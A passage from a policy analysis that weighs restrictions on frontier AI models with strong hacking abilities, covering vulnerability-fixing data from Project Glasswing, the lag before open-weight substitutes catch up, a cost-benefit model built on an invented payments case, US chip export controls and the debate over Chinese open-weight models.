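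| Everyone else | Only versions with safeguards against hacking | None |

The wider programme, which has three levels of access, included the newer Mythos 5.1. Security teams outside the programme could still do useful work with other models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

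In about a month, the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical.

Mozilla provides the clearest example of flaws being fixed as well as found. It found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It could fix flaws this quickly because it has paid engineers who know the code and can change it without asking anyone.

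Open-source software, which companies everywhere build into their own products, went much more slowly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the results were as follows:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Were real | 1,587 |
| Were real and as serious as reported | 1,094 |
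| Anthropic had passed on to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic gives several reasons. Many reports were recent, and software makers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count is probably too low. But many maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

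Maintainers fixed 75 serious flaws in the 45 days from 7 April to 22 May, or about 1.7 a day. At that pace, they would have fixed roughly 350 during a seven-month delay, over the 211 days from 7 April to 4 November. That is about 9% of the nearly 3,900 flaws that Anthropic had already found and expected to prove real and serious. Another month of delay would have added about 50 fixes. The pace may have risen after May, since Anthropic expected many more fixes soon.

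Counting every fix equally understates the benefit, because some projects matter far more than others. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices, that would have let a criminal's copy of a bank's website pass as genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed the flaw, and that one repair may have protected more people than dozens in obscure projects.

The restriction also does not account for all the fixes. The number of high and critical flaws that 21 large organisations recorded was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's free credits paid for a lot of extra searching, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Companies using Opus 4.7, which was on sale to the public, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks of the launch of Anthropic's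 security tool. Anthropic could have given defenders credits and tools without withholding anything. The restriction added time in which attackers did not have the same model.

### Fixes that users have not installed

A published fix protects users only once they install it, and attackers can learn from it that a flaw exists. Turning a fix into an exploit used to take scarce expertise, which gave users some time to update. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into exploits by itself.

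On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had also produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each cost roughly $1,000. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 from about the end of August, so for this kind of attack defenders had less than five months from the start of Project Glasswing, rather than the seven months between its start and Epoch AI's report.

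Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks, about as long as an open-source maintainer took, on average, to fix one serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

Fixing flaws faster would therefore not have been enough on its own. A hospital that installs updates once a month can remain exposed for weeks after a maintainer releases a fix, and each published fix gives attackers more to work from. Anthropic advised organisations to test and install updates sooner and to adopt protections that don't depend on any one fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. Any organisation could have taken those steps in April without access to Mythos Preview.

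## Choosing a restriction in light of the delay it buys

Restricting a frontier model usually delays the target by only a few months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the target would otherwise have done in that time, what everyone else loses, and how defenders use the time. A restriction that is worthwhile for three months can do more harm than good if it stays in force for nine.

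### Weighing the months

A first judgement needs four estimates:

- the delay for the target group, in months;
- the extra harm that the group would do each month if it had the capability;
- the monthly loss to legitimate users, and how many months they bear it;
- the cost of any wider speeding up of substitutes.

The net benefit is then

delay × monthly harm − duration × monthly loss − cost of acceleration.

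The delay a restriction causes is separate from how long the restriction lasts. The target group regains the capability as soon as it has a substitute, but legitimate users go without the model until the rule ends.

In an invented case, a new model is very good at breaking into online payment systems, and on 1 January a government limits it to a few approved banks. The targets are criminal gangs that would have used it at once. Open-weight models usually trail by six months at this kind of work. The gangs can save two months by combining several weaker models. The restriction also attracts investors to the substitutes, which brings them forward by another month. The delay is therefore

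6 − 2 − 1 = 3 months.

This subtraction assumes that the new money speeds up the combined system. If the money speeds up only the single model that would match the restricted one by itself, that model arrives after five months. The combined system still arrives after four, so the delay is four months.

Suppose the delay is three months and the gangs would steal an extra $40 million a month. Shops and security firms that can't use the model lose $15 million a month. The new investment also speeds up other criminal uses of AI, at a total cost of $20 million.

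| Restriction lasts | Harm avoided | Loss to legitimate users | Cost of acceleration | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $120 million | $45 million | $20 million | $55 million |
| 6 months | $120 million | $90 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 9 months | $120 million | $135 million | $20 million | −$35 million |

An official who mistook the six-month lag for the delay would expect a six-month restriction to prevent $240 million of harm and be worth $130 million, thirteen times its real value.

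The monthly harm is usually the hardest number to estimate, so it helps to work out how large it must be to justify a restriction. The three-month restriction costs $65 million, so it breaks even if the gangs would otherwise steal about $22 million a month. The official then only has to judge whether they would steal more or less than that.

Theft happens every month, so a three-month delay prevents three months of it. But a gang planning one large attack in January might carry it out in April instead, and then the delay prevents harm only if defenders use the extra time.

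### Checking what others already supply

If the target can already get the capability elsewhere, the delay is zero and the restriction has only drawbacks. US export law contains a version of this idea, called foreign availability. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that one country's controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, foreign availability exists for an item controlled on national security grounds when a comparable item is in fact available from a source outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The government can still keep the control if it decides that national security requires it.

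For physical goods, quantity often determines whether a foreign supplier can replace a restricted one. A factory that makes 500 machine tools a year can't replace a supplier of 5,000. But anyone can copy a file of weights, so a single published model can supply everyone who has the computers to run it. Whether it can replace a restricted model then depends mainly on whether it is good enough.

If Anthropic's later results are right, the directive of 12 June 2026 would have caused little delay, because a Chinese open-weight model could find the same vulnerabilities that had worried officials.

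The test's weakness is that it covers only what is available now. A control on something no foreign supplier offers would pass, even if a substitute were due next week. An official therefore also needs to forecast when the substitute will arrive.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied similar reasoning to AI in January 2025. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, it would therefore have stopped controlling the closed models they surpassed.

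*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the controls. That is true, but a licence requirement could do little about files that people in many countries had already downloaded. The exclusion's main drawback was that it also covered future releases, which a government can still stop.

The rule never took full effect. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the text remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including 4E091.

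The June directive, issued while the old rule was still dormant, went further by treating use of a model through an API as a controlled release. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014). Without 4E091, the government would need a new rule or another letter to a particular company to control closed weights.

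### Giving defenders time

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes the best case for a temporary restriction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which keeps advancing, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

Like Sytsma, Toner starts from the falling cost of reproducing a given capability. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government trying to keep a fixed capability from everyone would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of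 land.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. AI controls lack this advantage. Even with it, nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner proposes using the gap before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. A government can lengthen this buffer by delaying the capability's spread or forecasting it earlier. If the developer's tests in the payments case had given clear warning on 1 October, the banks would have had six months before the gangs got the capability on 1 April, three from the warning and three from the restriction. Better testing can give defenders as much time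 as a restriction does, without reducing legitimate users' access.

Many useful preparations don't involve AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, because limiting the spread of AI hinders beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

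Preparation can be worth as much as the delay itself. Suppose the banks use their three extra months for repairs they would not otherwise have made, and these cut theft by a quarter for a year. That saves another

$40 million × 25% × 12 = $120 million.

The strongest objection is that defenders may not be able to use the time a restriction buys. During Project Glasswing, many volunteer maintainers could not keep up with the reports of flaws. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, that several threats may arrive at once, and that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Better orchestration could be one such technique.

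Defence may be even harder in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Three extra months would help little with a vaccine programme that takes years, but they could be enough to stockpile masks.

A time-limited restriction therefore needs a plan before it starts. The plan should specify who will make the repairs, who will pay for them and when the restriction ends. Any extension should depend on evidence that the target group still lacks a substitute and that defenders are making progress.

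### Admitting verified users and allies

Verification reduces the cost of a restriction by letting most honest users back in. Suppose that identity checks in the payments case restore access to enough legitimate users to cut their loss from $15 million to $3 million a month, but that gangs which pass the checks still commit 10% of the theft. Over three months the net benefit is

$108 million − $9 million − $20 million = $79 million,

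compared with $55 million when only the approved banks had access. Verification would remain the better choice unless more than 30% of the theft got through. It also leaves fewer customers looking for a substitute, so it should speed up substitutes less.

The main objection is that determined organisations can disguise who they are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' outputs. Some organisations would therefore put a lot of effort into beating the checks for a security programme, but they might not succeed, because passing those checks is much harder than opening an ordinary account.

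Wider access for allies has a similar advantage. An ally with dependable access has less reason to fund a rival model, and its engineers can help repair software that both countries use. Exempting close allies from the June directive would have let British users, for example, keep using Fable 5, provided Anthropic could identify allies' citizens or organisations.

It is hard to decide who counts as an ally. The January 2025 rule gave its most generous terms to 18 partners and left out others, including Poland, a NATO member. Countries left off such a list have a new reason to look for substitutes, and those on it may still worry that the US will change its policy. More users in more countries also give an attacker more chances to steal or borrow a user's access.

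### Controlling computing power

Chip controls can delay the substitutes. If a shortage of chips lengthened the open-weight lag in the payments case from six months to eight, the delay for the gangs would grow from three months to five, even though nobody restricted the gangs' own computers.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tight chip controls, argues that they delay and degrade China's ability to train and use frontier models, and give the United States time to expand allied supply and put its own AI to use. The argument is strongest for large projects. Toner, who opposes indefinite limits on fixed capabilities, considers chip controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but thinks it is much more realistic to use them to reduce the number of organisations that can build a frontier training cluster.

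In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review of licences for NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips. But in May, BIS confirmed that its stricter licence requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

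A BIS rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. BIS enforces the rule through the supply of chips, which are much easier to count than users of a model.

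The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also takes account of the size of the numbers a chip handles. An NVIDIA H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

An eight-chip H100 server uses about 1% of that. The rule therefore targets large-scale training and hosting, and would not stop a gang from renting one server to run a finished model. It also applies only to customers based in the listed places.

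The new rule may already be slowing Chinese developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported on 26 November that the rule and stronger American measures against distillation were delaying flagship Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes developers under pressure from both. But the rule was only a week old, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so it is too early to say how many months either measure adds to the lag.

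Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the main objection, that developers such as DeepSeek can make up for scarce chips with more efficient algorithms and model designs. But efficiency helps American developers too, so it does not by itself remove the advantage of having more chips. It does mean a limit set today will allow better models next year.

### The US dispute over open weights

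American officials had considered restricting Chinese open-weight models well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025:

- placing several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off US access to their models without a licence;
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using the models;
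- allowing US companies to host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the government's powers over technology supply chains against them.

Officials who wanted to avoid new regulation blocked all four. By June 2026 a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

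Kimi K3, which was cheap and close to American models in general ability, revived the proposals in July. Some of the officials who had opposed them had left. The security case was weaker because a joint British and American evaluation on 23 July found K3's hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration instead focused on distillation, accusing Moonshot of copying Claude Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", but officials also said they supported open-weight models.

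On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sakana AI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing broad restrictions. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open-weight models, so they also had a commercial interest in opposing restrictions.

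Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated one. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model. He also argued that it would not address his greater fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

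Amodei instead proposed stricter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Anthropic would benefit from the first two measures because they would slow its competitors. The argument about misuse holds regardless of that interest, because a ban on business use would leave criminals free to download the same files.

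The White House chose a voluntary framework, agreed in early August, under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out using the framework to restrict open models after release. The framework left the question of Chinese models unresolved.

Since then the government has concentrated on discouraging the use of Chinese models and supporting American ones. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had still not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes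 two proposals to limit government use:

- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them.
- A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep a list of Chinese developers' models, and models derived from them, out of the Defense Department.

Such rules are easier to enforce than a general ban, because an agency can demand information from its suppliers. Compliance is still difficult to check. The House committees note that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where the model came from.

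In their November report, the committees recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction and working with allies on lasting rules. They also reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite a September report from an unnamed American developer that the latest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. If that is right, the delay for exploit-writing was about five months. Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 suggests a somewhat longer delay.

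### Limits on the most dangerous open weights

A government could ban the publication of only those models that tests show to be exceptionally dangerous. The argument for this is strong, because no one can control the weights once they are published. Publication also ends the delay for most attackers, so restricting a closed model achieves little if another developer publishes an equally dangerous one a month later.

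The objection to a limit in one country is that it may only change where people get their models. The best Chinese open-weight models are ahead of the best American ones, so a criminal willing to use a Chinese model would have lost nothing if the US government had stopped American developers from publishing weights. The limit would mostly have hurt American companies that avoid Chinese models. The July letter warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

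Lawfare gives an example of supply moving elsewhere. Within days of the June directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. As with Fugu, the directive may have helped promote these models, but it came too late to have caused their development.

A ban on using Chinese weights would also be hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says downloads could make enforcement nearly impossible. A government can act against hosting companies and large businesses, but it can't easily see what someone runs on a private server.

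Even so, a partial limit can be worthwhile when the possible harm is extreme. If a model created a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an epidemic costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion a month. A limit that delayed the model's spread by a week would then be worth about $230 million. Both the probability and the cost are guesses, but much lower figures could still justify a narrow limit. The same reasoning would not support stopping a model that mainly helps people write spam.

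Partial limits also work better when few developers can build the model. If only four companies can build it and three agree to withhold the weights, anyone who wants open weights has to wait for the fourth to release them. Once 20 companies can build it, the agreement has little value unless nearly all of them join.

Mandatory testing would identify the models that need a limit, without anyone having to decide in advance that all open weights are dangerous. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes requiring the same safety tests for Chinese models as for any others. Foreign developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate if access to the US market depended on passing. But a developer that didn't need American customers could ignore the requirement, and anyone could still download its weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective.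 He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten China too.

### Matching the restriction to the target

| Target | Most suitable restriction | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | Safeguards and identity checks on hosted models | A host that doesn't check its customers |
| Organised criminals | A short restriction while verified defenders make repairs | A capable open-weight model |
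| Rival companies | Limits on access to outputs, backed by contracts and account checks | Another model to learn from, or their own research |
| Rival states | Chip controls, coordinated with allies | Domestic chips and more efficient training |

Casual misusers give up easily, so even an imperfect barrier can stop many of them. Most will not rent a server to run a large model, but they can use a strong open-weight model through a hosting service for a few dollars. Checks on closed models alone would therefore miss much of this misuse, so hosts of the most capable open-weight models need similar safeguards.

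Organised criminals can pay for their own server and remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which the House committees estimate costs a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A restriction on closed models can delay such attackers only until an open-weight model is capable enough for their attacks, so the repairs have to be made before then.

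Rival companies may want to use a model or to train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. A competitor that loses ordinary access can switch to the next best model, so it loses only the difference between the two. Protecting the outputs from distillation may preserve more of a developer's lead. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new defences had reduced by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. The defences also cost Anthropic revenue and could disrupt some legitimate customers. Anthropic wants other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected service.

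A state with strong AI developers of its own loses little when an American company closes that state's accounts. Chips matter more to it, because it needs them to train new models and to run models for an army or a large economy. Just Security argues that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, now that open-weight models have spread innovation around the world. The delay may still be enough if the aim is to stay ahead during a particular period.

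When officials have several concerns about one model, separate rules usually do less harm than a single ban. A company can sell a version with strong safeguards to everyone, offer a less restricted version to verified defenders, and guard the weights against theft by states. Each rule can have its own end date. The limit on the public version's hacking ability might end when an open-weight model offers the ability being withheld, while the weights stay protected for as long as a rival could learn something from them.
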